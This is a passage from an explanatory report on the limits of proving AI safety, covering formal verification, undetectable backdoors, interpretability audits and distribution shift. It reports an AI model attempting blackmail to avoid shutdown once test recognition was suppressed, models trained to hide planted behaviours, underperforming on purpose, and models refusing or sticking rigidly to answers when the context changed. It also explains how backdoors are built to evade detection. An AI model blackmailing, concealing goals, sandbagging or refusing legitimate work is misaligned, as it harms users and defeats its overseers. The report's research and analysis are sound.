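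This gap looks fixable in principle. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) studies networks that compute with numbers stored in a limited number of bits, and finds that verification remains in NP for the standard kind of specification. Tools that reason about the arithmetic a network actually uses therefore needn't be fundamentally slower than today's, though they would still face the growth in the number of cases.

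### Randomized smoothing

With bounds and splits, the verifier must work through the whole network. Randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box, so it can handle much larger networks. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter worked out the exact guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

The method takes any classifier, adds random noise to the input many times, and returns the class that comes up most often. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Suppose the top class comes up with probability at least pA, and every other class with probability at most pB. Then the majority answer stays the same for every input within a distance of

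R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a fraction p of a standard normal distribution lies, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28.

This is because moving the input moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap heavily if the move is small. Even in the worst arrangement of the classes, a move of distance d can bring the top class's probability no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ) and a rival's no higher than Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + d/σ). These bounds are equal when d = R.

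With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. In a photograph made up of 150,528 colour values, each between 0 and 1, an attacker staying within this radius can change one value by 0.64, or every value by about 0.0017, which is less than half a step on the usual 256-level scale. More noise gives a larger radius for the same probabilities, but it makes the image harder to classify, so the probabilities get worse.

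The certificate covers all inputs in the neighbourhood, but it holds only with a chosen level of confidence because the developer has to estimate pA from samples. It applies to the noisy majority vote, not the original network, so anyone who deploys the weights without the vote loses the guarantee. It also doesn't certify that the answer is right, so a smoothed classifier that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign will make the same mistake throughout the certified neighbourhood.

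For a chatbot, a small change in wording can change the right answer. Adding "not" to a question can reverse it. If a nurse and a patient sent the hospital's assistant messages that were identical except for the role field, a guarantee that it gives the same answer to similar messages would be harmful.

### Why "harmful answer" is hard to specify

All the proofs so far depend on a specification that a program can evaluate. For ACAS Xu, a program can compute the distance to the other aircraft directly from the inputs, and the advice is one of five outputs, so a rule like "never advise clear of conflict when the other aircraft is within a given distance" translates into a few inequalities. For image classifiers, the specification starts from one picture whose label is known and requires the network to give nearby pictures the same label.

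"Never gives a harmful answer" has no comparable translation. According to *Science of Safe AI*, formal verification often cannot handle semantic properties, which concern meaning, because they typically have no analytical form. The hospital could forbid any output that contains a number followed by "mg". A program can check that rule exactly, but it would miss "half a gram" and block a harmless sentence about the mg of salt in a patient's lunch. Adding exceptions would not turn the rule into a definition of harm.

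The developer could instead train a second network to recognise harmful answers and use that as the specification. A proof would then show that the assistant never produces an answer the second network flags. If the second network misses "half a gram", the proof doesn't rule out that answer. The verifier would also have to analyse both networks together, which makes the scaling problem worse.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way around this with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may set an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

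For a program that controls a sedative pump, the world model would be a set of equations for how the drug builds up in the blood and leaves it, with a range to cover differences between patients. The specification would be that the concentration never exceeds a certain level. The verifier would have to show that no sequence of pump settings the program can produce breaks that limit for any patient in the range. This replaces "harmful" with a measurable quantity and includes the environment, here the patient's body, in the guarantee.

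Much then depends on the world model. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs concern symbols, and that guarantees about the physical world can at best cover rough approximations of it. He also thinks the threats people worry about most, such as engineered pathogens, involve too much biology and too many unmeasured conditions to model precisely.

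A partial reply is that the model doesn't have to be precise if it errs on the side of caution. The pump's equations can allow for unusually sensitive patients, and the program will then give everyone less sedative. But a patient more sensitive than the equations allow for still gets too much, even though the proof remains valid. The reply works best for systems with few inputs and well-understood physics. For a general assistant, the world model would have to include what people do after reading advice, and nobody has such a model. Dalrymple and his co-authors accept that building good world models is a major unsolved problem, so the dispute is mostly about how far the approach can extend beyond narrow uses.

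### What undecidability rules out

Some researchers make a stronger claim, that mathematics rules out proofs of AI safety altogether. They usually start from Rice's theorem of 1953, which applies to any property that concerns what programs compute, not how they are written, and that some programs have and others lack. "Never produces an unacceptable output" is such a property. The theorem shows that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given property of this kind.

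Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, explain the idea with an adversarial program. Suppose a verifier could judge every AI program correctly. Someone could then write a program that runs the verifier on its own code and does the opposite of the verdict, producing a bad output if judged "aligned" and behaving perfectly if judged "misaligned". The verdict is wrong in both cases, so no verifier can be right about every program.

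Melo and colleagues stress that the theorem concerns a verifier that must handle arbitrary programs, whereas developers choose which programs they build. They therefore don't conclude that safe AI is unprovable. They propose starting from components with proven properties and combining them only in ways that preserve those properties. They also want every system to be certain to halt, since a judge can't evaluate an output that never arrives. An ordinary network always halts because it performs a fixed number of operations. A language model in an agent loop may run forever, so they suggest a counter that forces the loop to stop.

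The simplest construction by Melo and colleagues puts a judge after the network. The judge is a function that accepts or rejects each output, and whenever it rejects one, the system returns a fallback that the judge is known to accept. The system's final output therefore passes the judge for every input, no matter what the weights are. This guarantee comes from the architecture, but this report classes the judge as an external control. The guarantee also assumes that somebody can write the judge, which Melo and colleagues acknowledge is the main practical difficulty. It is trivial to write a judge that checks whether an output is a number between 0 and 1, but one that rejects harmful answers would need the same missing specification of harm.

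Rice's theorem is even less of an obstacle to verifying a single model with fixed weights. If the input and output have a maximum length and the software picks outputs by a fixed rule, the model computes a finite function. In principle, a program could run the model on every input and check every answer, so the question is decidable. The self-referential trick also fails, because a network with a fixed amount of computation can't run a verifier that needs vastly more.

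Checking every input is still infeasible in practice. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, inputs of 1,000 tokens. A computer that had tested a billion billion inputs per second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10³⁶. Current models also accept much longer inputs. The obstacle for a fixed model is therefore the amount of computation, which clever methods can sometimes reduce. Reluplex, for example, verified properties of the ACAS Xu networks without enumerating their inputs.

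Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, a preprint, accepts that anyone could in principle verify one fixed finite system by exhaustive search. He objects that this buys only a local guarantee. By a theorem of Boris Trakhtenbrot from 1950, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary logical statement holds in all finite structures, and Gumbau Mezquita applies this to certifying safety across every possible finite hardware configuration. He adds that even a single finite system can be intractable to check in the worst case. (He overstates this slightly. His assumption, P ≠ PSPACE, rules out methods whose running time grows as a fixed power of the problem's size, but it doesn't establish that the time must be exponential.)

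Whether the objection matters depends on what the guarantee is for. Gumbau Mezquita considers a general intelligence that rewrites itself and could become any of those configurations. A hospital that runs one frozen model on known machines needs a proof about that system, not about all possible hardware, and neither Rice's theorem nor Trakhtenbrot's rules out such a proof.

He also derives a trilemma in which no verifier of the general kind he considers can be sound, complete and tractable at once. Existing verification tools already have a version of this limitation. Interval bounds are sound and fast, but they sometimes fail to prove a true statement, as with y ≤ 1.5. That may be acceptable for a safety decision, because a developer can decline to deploy any system the verifier fails to approve. But some safe systems would never be approved, including practically any safe language model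 today.

Verification is easier when developers design a system for it. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a machine-checked proof that the core of an operating system called seL4 behaves as specified. Rice's theorem applies to operating systems as well as to AI, but they had written seL4 with verification in mind. Some researchers now train neural networks to be easier to verify by rewarding tight bounds during training. The 2026 competition included image classifiers trained this way on a set of small photographs in ten classes. One labels 83.5% of the test images correctly. For 66% of the test images, verification proves that its label is correct and stays correct when pixel values shift by up to 2/255. For shifts of up to 8/255, a network with the same design reaches 57% accuracy and 35% certified accuracy. Ordinary networks exceed 95% accuracy on the same photographs, but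 without any certificate.

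## Opacity and what inspecting the weights can establish

Researchers proved properties of the ACAS Xu networks without needing to know what any neuron in them does. A network can therefore have guaranteed properties even if nobody understands how it works, so opacity rules out guarantees only if it means more than a lack of understanding.

Suppose the hospital buys its assistant from an outside supplier, receives all the weights, and wants to know whether some secret phrase makes the assistant reveal sedative doses to patients. Inspecting the weights could fail to settle this for two reasons. Researchers may not yet know how to read such a fact from the weights, a kind of opacity that research can end. Or there may be no feasible computation that extracts the fact, just as there is none for reading a well-encrypted file without the key. Only this second, computational kind of opacity could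 support the claim that inspection will never deliver a guarantee, and the claim would cover only a particular fact about a particular class of networks, and only inspectors who have nothing but the weights.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that makes a model do what an attacker wants when the input contains a trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays a company to train a loan-approval program. The program does well on the bank's test cases, but the company can sell applicants a small change to their application, such as different final digits in the loan amount, that always gets the loan approved.

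The attacker has two algorithms. One trains a classifier and produces a secret key. The other takes the key and any input x, and returns a nearby input x′ to which the classifier gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell a backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

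In the black-box version, the inspector can only send inputs and look at the outputs. The attacker can take any finished classifier and add a component that checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature. Anyone can check such a signature, but only the holder of the secret key can produce one. To find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ, the inspector would have to forge a signature. Testing therefore fails to find the backdoor, but inspecting the weights may reveal it. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that the checking component is easy to discover in the weights.

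In the white-box version, the inspector also gets the weights and the training data. Goldwasser, Kim and their co-authors achieved this for two simple kinds of network that rely on random numbers in their first layer. In one of them, an honest trainer draws each neuron's incoming weights from a normal distribution that is equally spread in every direction, N(0, I). The attacker draws them from

N(0, I + θvvᵀ),

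where v is a secret direction with few non-zero coordinates and θ is a small number. The weights then vary slightly more along v than along other directions. Adding a multiple of v to an input pushes many neurons further than usual, and their combined effect can change the answer.

To detect the backdoor, an inspector must decide whether a collection of random-looking vectors has slightly too much spread along some unknown sparse direction, a problem statisticians call sparse PCA detection. There are about 10⁵⁷ ways to choose 30 coordinates out of 1,000, too many to try them all. The result depends on the unproven cryptographic assumption that no efficient alternative exists when θ is small enough. Anyone who built an efficient detector would also have solved a problem that researchers believe to be intractable for reasons unrelated to backdoors. Eggen and colleagues add that the protection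 is weaker than cryptographers usually require, because the detector's advantage over guessing shrinks towards zero only slowly as the network grows.

This result limits the proofs of robustness discussed in the previous section. An efficient program might inspect only a network's weights and certify that no small change to an input alters the answer. If it never certifies falsely, it must reject backdoored networks. It must then also reject practically every honestly trained network in the class, even if those networks are robust, because otherwise its output would distinguish the two kinds, which the result rules out.

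*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) notes, however, that in one of the two 2022 white-box constructions, someone without the key can efficiently find better adversarial inputs than the key provides. That backdoor therefore gives the attacker no advantage over anyone else.

### Extending the result to modern networks

Bogdanov and colleagues avoid this weakness and extend the result to deep networks. Their construction requires that the first layer be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, that the later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and that the inputs be whole numbers. The backdoor is a secret vector z such that x and x + z produce almost the same output for every input x. An attacker could use it to disguise one image as another. Even someone with unlimited computing power can't reliably distinguish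 the backdoored network from an honest one, because honest networks of this kind also contain such pairs of inputs. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody can find the pairs efficiently without knowing z.

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) insert backdoors into ordinary pre-trained image classifiers by editing the final layers, and add random noise to the weights to hide the edit. On a standard set of small photographs, between 93.5% and 99.6% of triggered images were assigned to the attacker's chosen class, and accuracy on normal images fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. They prove that, if sparse PCA is computationally hard, no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored network from a clean one with the same kind of noise.

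Eggen and colleagues object that a clean network with added noise doesn't occur naturally. Choudhary and colleagues argue that such a network gives the same answers as the original, so a detector that flagged it would raise a false alarm. Both points are fair, and they matter to different people. A website that distributes models might accept some false alarms and refuse all weights with suspicious noise, and the proof doesn't show that this policy would fail.

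Eggen and colleagues insert a backdoor without adding noise, by strengthening a direction that the network already uses to distinguish two classes. Across 16 pairs of classes in photographs and medical images, the backdoor succeeded on 85% to 100% of triggered images, and Neural Cleanse, a well-known detector, missed it every time. But the clean networks also misclassified up to 96% of the same triggered images, so in some cases the backdoor added little. More importantly, Eggen and colleagues only conjecture that no practical test can detect their edit. A proof would probably need a mathematical description of how trained weights are distributed, which nobody has.

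These experiments all used image classifiers. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 construction that covers language models, but it is far too inefficient to use, and even its models without backdoors have to contain deliberately scrambled circuits. So nobody has proved that a feasible test for backdoors is impossible for the kind of language model a hospital would buy, though nobody has such a test.

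### Removing or reconstructing a backdoor

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes defences that remove any backdoor in a model without first checking whether it has one, and compares this to washing your hands without checking them for germs.

The idea is simplest when the right answers follow a linear rule f, for which f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r). The defender picks a random r, queries the model on x + r and r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. This avoids querying the model on x itself, which an attacker may have chosen. If the model is accurate on nearly all random inputs, both answers are probably right. The defender repeats this with other values of r and combines the results. The actual method needs more care because the random inputs must resemble the data on which the model is accurate. Randomized smoothing doesn't provide the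 same protection because it only queries points near x, and an attacker could have corrupted the model's answers at all of them.

The guarantee holds however the backdoor got in, and the defender doesn't need to see the weights. But it requires the right answers to be close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain other simple functions, such as shallow decision trees. No such function is known for judging whether a paragraph of medical advice is harmful. The more efficient versions also run an extra procedure around the model for each input, so the protection is outside the weights.

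Another defence mentioned in the 2022 paper is for the buyer to supply the random numbers for training. The paper's white-box backdoors need only rigged random numbers, so this stops them if the supplier can prove it ran the agreed procedure. It doesn't help a buyer who relies on the supplier to decide how to train the model.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who install a backdoor by poisoning the training data. The model is trained on examples labelled by whether they should trigger the bad behaviour, and it has to learn the rule from them. Kaneko argues that if this training installs the trigger rule, then the training procedure is itself a method for learning that rule, so a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by running the same procedure. If the rule is too hard for any efficient method to learn, the attacker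 can't install it this way.

He tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the secret rule depended on one position in the list, the attackers' models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders reconstructed it with 85% to 93%. When the rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both sides stayed at about 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing. The attackers' models had memorised many of their training examples without learning the rule.

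Getting the examples is difficult for the defender. If the hospital had thousands of messages that trigger the backdoor, it would already know the backdoor existed. Kaneko also tried an existing method that searches the model for likely triggers. It provided good enough examples when the rule required up to about eight secret strings to appear together, but most runs failed when the rule required ten.

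The results cover different ways of installing a backdoor:

| Result | How the backdoor gets in | Where it applies | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues (2022), signatures | Component added to a finished model | Any classifier | No efficient test by queries alone |
| Goldwasser and colleagues (2022), random features | Rigged random numbers | Two simple network types | No efficient test, even with the weights |
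| Bogdanov and colleagues | Rigged random first layer | Deep networks under three restrictions | No reliable test at all |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Edited weights plus noise | Pre-trained image classifiers | No efficient test against a noisy clean copy |
| Eggen and colleagues | Edited weights | Two modern image architectures | Undetectability conjectured |
| Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) | Any route | Tasks with simple right answers | Removal without detection |
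| Kaneko | Labels of poisoned data | Any model trained that way | Reconstruction from equally many examples |

All of the hardness results assume that someone deliberately rigs the random numbers or edits the weights, so they don't cover a developer who trained a model honestly and worries about a bad tendency that arose by accident. Kaneko's argument suggests that training on examples won't produce a cryptographic lock by itself, because the model would have to learn it. So if an accidental fault is hidden, the more likely reason is that nobody knows how to read the weights well enough.

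### Searching models for planted behaviour

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a network. They can measure their progress with an auditing game, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and another tries to find it. In a 2025 game by Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams found the hidden objective. In another game that year, by Taylor and colleagues, the auditors could not identify models that deliberately underperformed from inputs and outputs alone.

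Human teams can't replay a game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) automated the search in *AuditBench*. They made 56 versions of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. One version flatters every user, and another subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy. The researchers also trained the models not to confess. An investigator agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses, succeeding if any of them matched the planted behaviour. It tried 16 times per model with each set of tools.

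With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a helper model to write many plain-text openings, which the audited model continued outside its usual chat format. Tools that read or changed the model's internal numbers did worse. On the models easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on models trained more strongly not to confess, they lowered it slightly. One such tool, meant to make models more honest, cut the overall rate to 22.3% because it made models admit to faults they didn't have, which misled the investigator.

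A similar black-box tool worked well on models that give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The investigator rarely discovered this behavior by chatting with the models. The tool had them write the user's next message, and they wrote messages in which the user claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator followed up on this clue and identified the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of the models.

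A guarantee depends on how much an auditor can conclude from finding nothing. Suppose one in ten models has a hidden behaviour and an audit finds it 58% of the time, with no false alarms. If the audit finds nothing, the chance that the model has one falls from 10% to about 4.5%, which is useful evidence but far from a guarantee. The calculation also favours the audit, because the investigator knew there was something to find and had ten guesses.

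The real rate could be higher than in this experiment, because a stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5 might find more. It could also be lower. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning can leave readable traces, so behaviours that arise more diffusely during training may be harder to find.

### Reading what a model hasn't written

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduces a more direct way to look inside a model, called the Jacobian lens or J-lens. As a model processes text, each layer updates a long list of numbers for every token. The J-lens estimates how a small change to those numbers would affect the words the model produces, now or later. It averages this effect over 1,000 prompts to separate a general readiness to produce a word from the details of one context. The lens then gives a ranked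 list of words for any point in a text.

The researchers applied the lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a test scenario where an AI assistant with access to company emails learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. Before the model had written anything, the lens's list of words included "leverage" and "scandal" as the model processed the emails about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" at the shutdown announcement. The lens also gave relevant words for two models with planted faults, such as "secretly" and "trick" for one that tended to write malicious code.

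This is impressive because the words appeared on ordinary prompts and pointed towards the fault. However, the lens mostly finds concepts that fit into a single token, and the researchers don't claim that all misaligned reasoning passes through the part of the network the lens reads. They found that sufficiently automatic processing can bypass that part, and they say a well-practised bad behaviour might do the same. So an auditor can learn a lot from seeing the word "trick" on the list, much more than from its absence.

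Researchers have set different expectations for such methods. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the company aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued the same year in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that it should be one layer of defence among several. These positions are compatible, because a method could detect most problems and still miss a deceptive model. A guarantee would also have to cover the problems the method misses.

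### Turning understanding into proofs

Interpretability can also help establish a guarantee by making a proof shorter. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues developed this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained small networks, similar in design to language models, to output the largest number in a list, then tried to prove how accurate the networks were.

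If each list has four numbers between 0 and 63, there are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible lists. Running the network on all of them gives its exact accuracy without any understanding of how it works, but the work multiplies by 64 with each extra number. If a researcher discovers that the network gives most weight to the largest number and copies it to the output, a proof can check how much more weight the network gives larger numbers than smaller ones, and whether it copies each number correctly. That takes far fewer steps than going through every list.

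A proof that relies on such a neat description gives a looser bound, because real networks follow the description only approximately and the proof has to assume the worst about everything the description leaves out. Gross and his co-authors compared 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding, and more faithful descriptions of the network gave tighter bounds. The tightness of the bound is therefore also a good test of an explanation, because a plausible explanation that misses something important will produce a weak bound.

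The main obstacle was that many small errors with no apparent structure added up through the network. Wilson Wu and colleagues later applied the approach to networks that combine rearrangements of five objects, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for only 45% of the networks they trained. These networks are tiny, and their tasks have exactly defined right answers. A proof of 95% accuracy over all inputs still allows failure on one in twenty, so it doesn't guarantee safety.

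### Adapters that cannot hide a certain channel

Inspection is much easier when the model's builder helps. *ServeGuard* (Dahlem and Vieira, 2026) applies this to adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change how an existing model behaves. A customer who downloads an adapter from a stranger might run a monitor that checks the model's internal numbers for signs of trouble, but the monitor may cover only some of them. One monitor on the old language model GPT-2 misses 640 of 768 dimensions, and a malicious adapter could respond to a signal there.

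Searching for such an adapter doesn't work, because honest adapters also use the invisible dimensions. Dahlem and Vieira instead have the publisher build the adapter so that it can't read them. Write h for the internal numbers and M for the matrix that produces what the monitor sees, Mh. An adapter of the usual kind adds BAh, where A determines what it reads and B what it writes. The publisher must choose A so that

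A = CM

for some matrix C. The adapter then adds BCMh, which depends on h only through Mh. If a hidden signal δ is invisible to the monitor, then Mδ = 0, so the adapter's response to it is zero as well. For example, if h consists of three numbers and the monitor only sees the first two, the adapter can use any combination of those two but never the third.

The publisher uses a zero-knowledge proof to show the customer that A has this form without revealing A. Producing a proof took 6.4 to 48 seconds, and checking it took less than half a second. In tests on a model with half a billion parameters, adapters built this way kept 98% to 99% of their usefulness.

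This is an exact, static guarantee about weights, and it requires no understanding of how the original model works. It is compatible with the undetectable backdoors because the customer doesn't have to decide whether an arbitrary set of weights contains a backdoor. But it covers only one channel. The adapter can still respond to a trigger in the dimensions the monitor reads, and the monitor then has to detect it. The original model may also use the dimensions the monitor can't read. Dahlem and Vieira assume, rather than prove, that the monitor measures something relevant to safety.

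### Medicines, people and subjects that recognise a test

One objection to the opacity premise is that society relies on many things it doesn't understand. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, though scientists still can't fully explain how they work. Hospitals employ nurses without inspecting their brains. In both cases, people rely on tests and track records.

The objection refutes the claim that trust requires understanding. But a drug trial supports predictions about later patients because the drug acts the same way during the trial as it does afterwards. A molecule can't respond to being in a trial, although patients and doctors can, which is why trials use placebos and conceal who received what. Even so, regulators keep collecting reports of side effects after approval, so medicine doesn't rely on a static guarantee either.

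A model that behaves well only when tested resembles a dishonest employee, who may behave perfectly during a probation period. Employers deal with this through external controls such as surprise audits, locked cabinets and rules that require two signatures. A developer has an advantage over an employer because it can copy a model and test it thousands of times, but repetition doesn't help if the model responds to signs of a test in the same way every time.

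Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, and the J-lens experiments provide direct evidence that it can affect test results. In the blackmail scenario, the lens also surfaced words like "fake" and "fictional", and in 71% of runs Sonnet 4.5 stated in its reasoning that the situation was a test. It didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. After the researchers removed the internal directions linked to such words, the model stated that the situation was a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

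By the rule of three, 0 in 180 runs would give an upper bound of about 1.7%. This assumes that the runs were independent, though they used only six different prompts. The bound applies to situations in which the model recognises a test, but the developer wants to know about those in which it doesn't. More runs of the same test would have tightened the bound, but they wouldn't have covered those situations.

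In most of the altered runs the model still refused, often on the ground that blackmail is wrong, so its good behaviour didn't depend only on recognising the test. The 7% figure isn't an estimate of how often it would blackmail a real executive, because removing directions puts the network into a state it doesn't normally enter. Evaluators can use the same technique to look for behaviour that a normal test would miss, but only as long as the lens can detect signs that the model has recognised the test.

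## Distribution shift and how trained safety behaviour generalises

Developers train and test a model in some situations, and people then use it in others, where it may behave differently. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test is an extreme case of this problem. How far the trained behaviour carries over depends partly on what has changed.

Suppose the hospital's developers trained the assistant on questions about sedatives, and it learned not to give patients a dose. Four kinds of shift could then cause trouble:

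- New topics. A patient asks about insulin. The right behaviour is the same as before, but no training example covered it.
- New situations in which the safe action is different. A relative writes that a patient at home has stopped breathing after an opioid overdose, and that there is an antidote spray in the cupboard. Refusing to say how much to use is now the dangerous choice.
- Inputs chosen by an adversary. Somebody who wants the sedative dose keeps trying until a message works. An input that would hardly ever occur by chance then occurs on purpose.
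- Long autonomous tasks. The hospital connects the same model to the pharmacy's ordering system and lets it work all weekend. It learned from conversations of a few messages, and now it takes thousands of actions, each of which affects what it reads next.

### A bound on the error in use

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out how much a change of inputs can hurt a trained classifier. One of their examples is a spam filter that learns from the email of current users and then goes to a new user. For any rule that sorts inputs into two classes, they prove that

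error in use ≤ error in testing + distance + misfit.

To define the distance, consider every pair of rules that the training method could have produced. Each pair disagrees on some fraction of the test emails and on some fraction of the new user's emails. The distance is the largest gap between those two fractions for any pair. The misfit is the lowest total error, in testing plus in use, that any single rule could achieve. If the filter gets 1% of the test emails wrong, the distance is 0.05 and the misfit is 0.02, then it gets at most 8% of the new user's emails wrong. (The full theorem adds a margin for estimating the distance from samples.)

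Roughly speaking, a developer can estimate the distance by collecting some of the new user's emails, unlabelled, and measuring how well a second program can tell them from the old ones. For a general assistant, though, the developer can't collect the new inputs before release, because they will depend on users who haven't signed up, tools that don't exist yet and the model's own earlier actions. The developer could use last month's traffic instead, but the bound would then cover next month only if the two months are alike, which is what is in doubt. An adversary makes this worse by choosing inputs after seeing what the model does.

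The distance also grows with the number of rules that training could produce, because every extra rule adds pairs that might disagree. A large neural network can represent so many rules that some pair probably agrees on nearly every test input and disagrees on nearly every input in use. The distance is then close to 1, and the bound allows an error rate of 100%.

*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that the misfit can be large even when the distance is zero. If the test questions all come from nurses and the real ones all come from patients, in the same words and with no role field, any rule that is right for the nurses is wrong for the patients. More training wouldn't help, but a verified role field would, because it lets the model tell the two groups apart.

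The discussion so far concerns an upper limit, and a model may do far better than that. Experiments are needed to find out whether trained safety behaviour does carry over.

### Refusals across topics

*Unpredictable Safety* (Bugaud, 2026) measured how often models help with seven types of harm. Each type had 20 scenarios, written once as a request to analyse the harm and once as a request to help commit it. Five open-weight models with 12 to 70 billion parameters answered every version three times, giving 4,200 answers. Gemma 3, one of the five, scored all the answers, including its own, and counted an answer as compliant if it gave substantive harmful guidance. Bugaud then repeated the test on five closed models: GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2 and three versions of Claude. The table gives average compliance with the requests to help commit harm.

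| Type of harm | Open-weight models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Human trafficking | 14.7% | 0.0% |
| Corruption | 21.7% | 0.0% |
| Environmental crime | 24.7% | 3.7% |
| Election manipulation | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| Labour abuses | 49.7% | 3.7% |
| Scientific fraud | 69.7% | 16.4% |
| Surveillance | 85.7% | 9.4% |

The open-weight column has a 71-point spread, and single models also varied widely across types of harm. Llama 3.3 never helped with environmental crime, but it helped with surveillance about half the time. Compliance among the labour abuses ranged from 0% for exploiting migrants to 84% for monitoring workers, so testing one scenario per type of harm wouldn't have been enough. The models' ability to recognise harm generalised better than their refusals. In 79% of the surveillance cases, a model identified the harm when asked for an analysis but still helped when asked to design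 the system.

It is less clear how much of this is a failure to generalise, because developers may never have intended their models to refuse some of these requests. Companies often monitor their workers legally, and Bugaud observes that compliance was highest for harms without a dedicated US criminal law. Bugaud also chose the seven types of harm to differ in how US criminal law treats them, so the spread in compliance isn't an estimate of the spread across topics in general. No human checked the scores, although a second model reached the same verdict on compliance in 95% of a sample. The results are still a reason not to assume that a model that refuses requests about trafficking will refuse similarly on other topics.

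The closed models complied much less, and mostly with requests about the same two topics. Claude Opus 4.7 complied with only 0.2% of requests. But Bugaud reached these models through GitHub Copilot, a commercial coding product with its own instructions and filters, so the low rates are for deployed systems and can't be attributed to the weights alone.

### When the safe action changes

In Bugaud's scenarios the right answer was always to refuse. Choi and Kwon (2026), in *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, tested cases in which the right answer changes. They took 351 multiple-choice dilemmas from an existing safety benchmark and added a short update to each that makes a different option the right one. In one scenario from their separate test of agents, a background process is writing heavily to a file server at the time of a scheduled compression job, so the sensible choice is to log it and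 wait. The update reports that the process has overwritten more than 4,000 files in 90 seconds with what looks like encrypted data, which makes waiting the worst choice.

Choi and Kwon call a model brittle on an item if it chose the right option before the update and still chose it afterwards. Across 12 models, this happened on 32.4% of the safety items and 15.1% of everyday commonsense questions with the same kind of update, a gap of 17.4 points before rounding. The gap ranged from 0.8 points for Qwen3-32B to 55.8 for Llama 3.1 8B. In 121 written explanations of failures, every model except Llama 3.1 8B mentioned the update each time, but in 76% of the explanations the model rejected the type of action whatever the circumstances.

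Choi and Kwon acknowledge that a model wary of manipulation will score as brittle, because the update arrives as text, just as an attacker's false claim would. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stuck to its original answer on 43.8% of the items, more than the other three proprietary models, and in 67% of its explained failures it treated the update as invented or manipulative. Choi and Kwon consider this excessive suspicion, partly because the model showed none of it on the commonsense questions. That argument is weaker than it looks, because attackers have much more reason to lie about an emergency than about a commonsense question.

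Some of the scoring is debatable too. In one item, Claude was marked as failing because it refused to run a hidden process when refusing meant losing a major research result. Many people who oversee AI systems would want it to refuse. The test also didn't measure whether models believed false updates, so a model that believed every update could get a perfect score, even though it would give the sedative dose to anybody who invented an emergency.

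The same difficulty affects controls outside the model. In the test of agents, three filters that received only the proposed action caught none of the 24 actions that an update had made harmful, while a judge model that also received the sensor readings caught all 24.

### From conversations to long tasks

Longer tasks are more likely to include a harmful action, even if the model's tendencies stay the same. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, a conversation with a single action goes wrong 0.01% of the time. A task with 5,000 actions goes wrong about 39% of the time, assuming the actions are independent.

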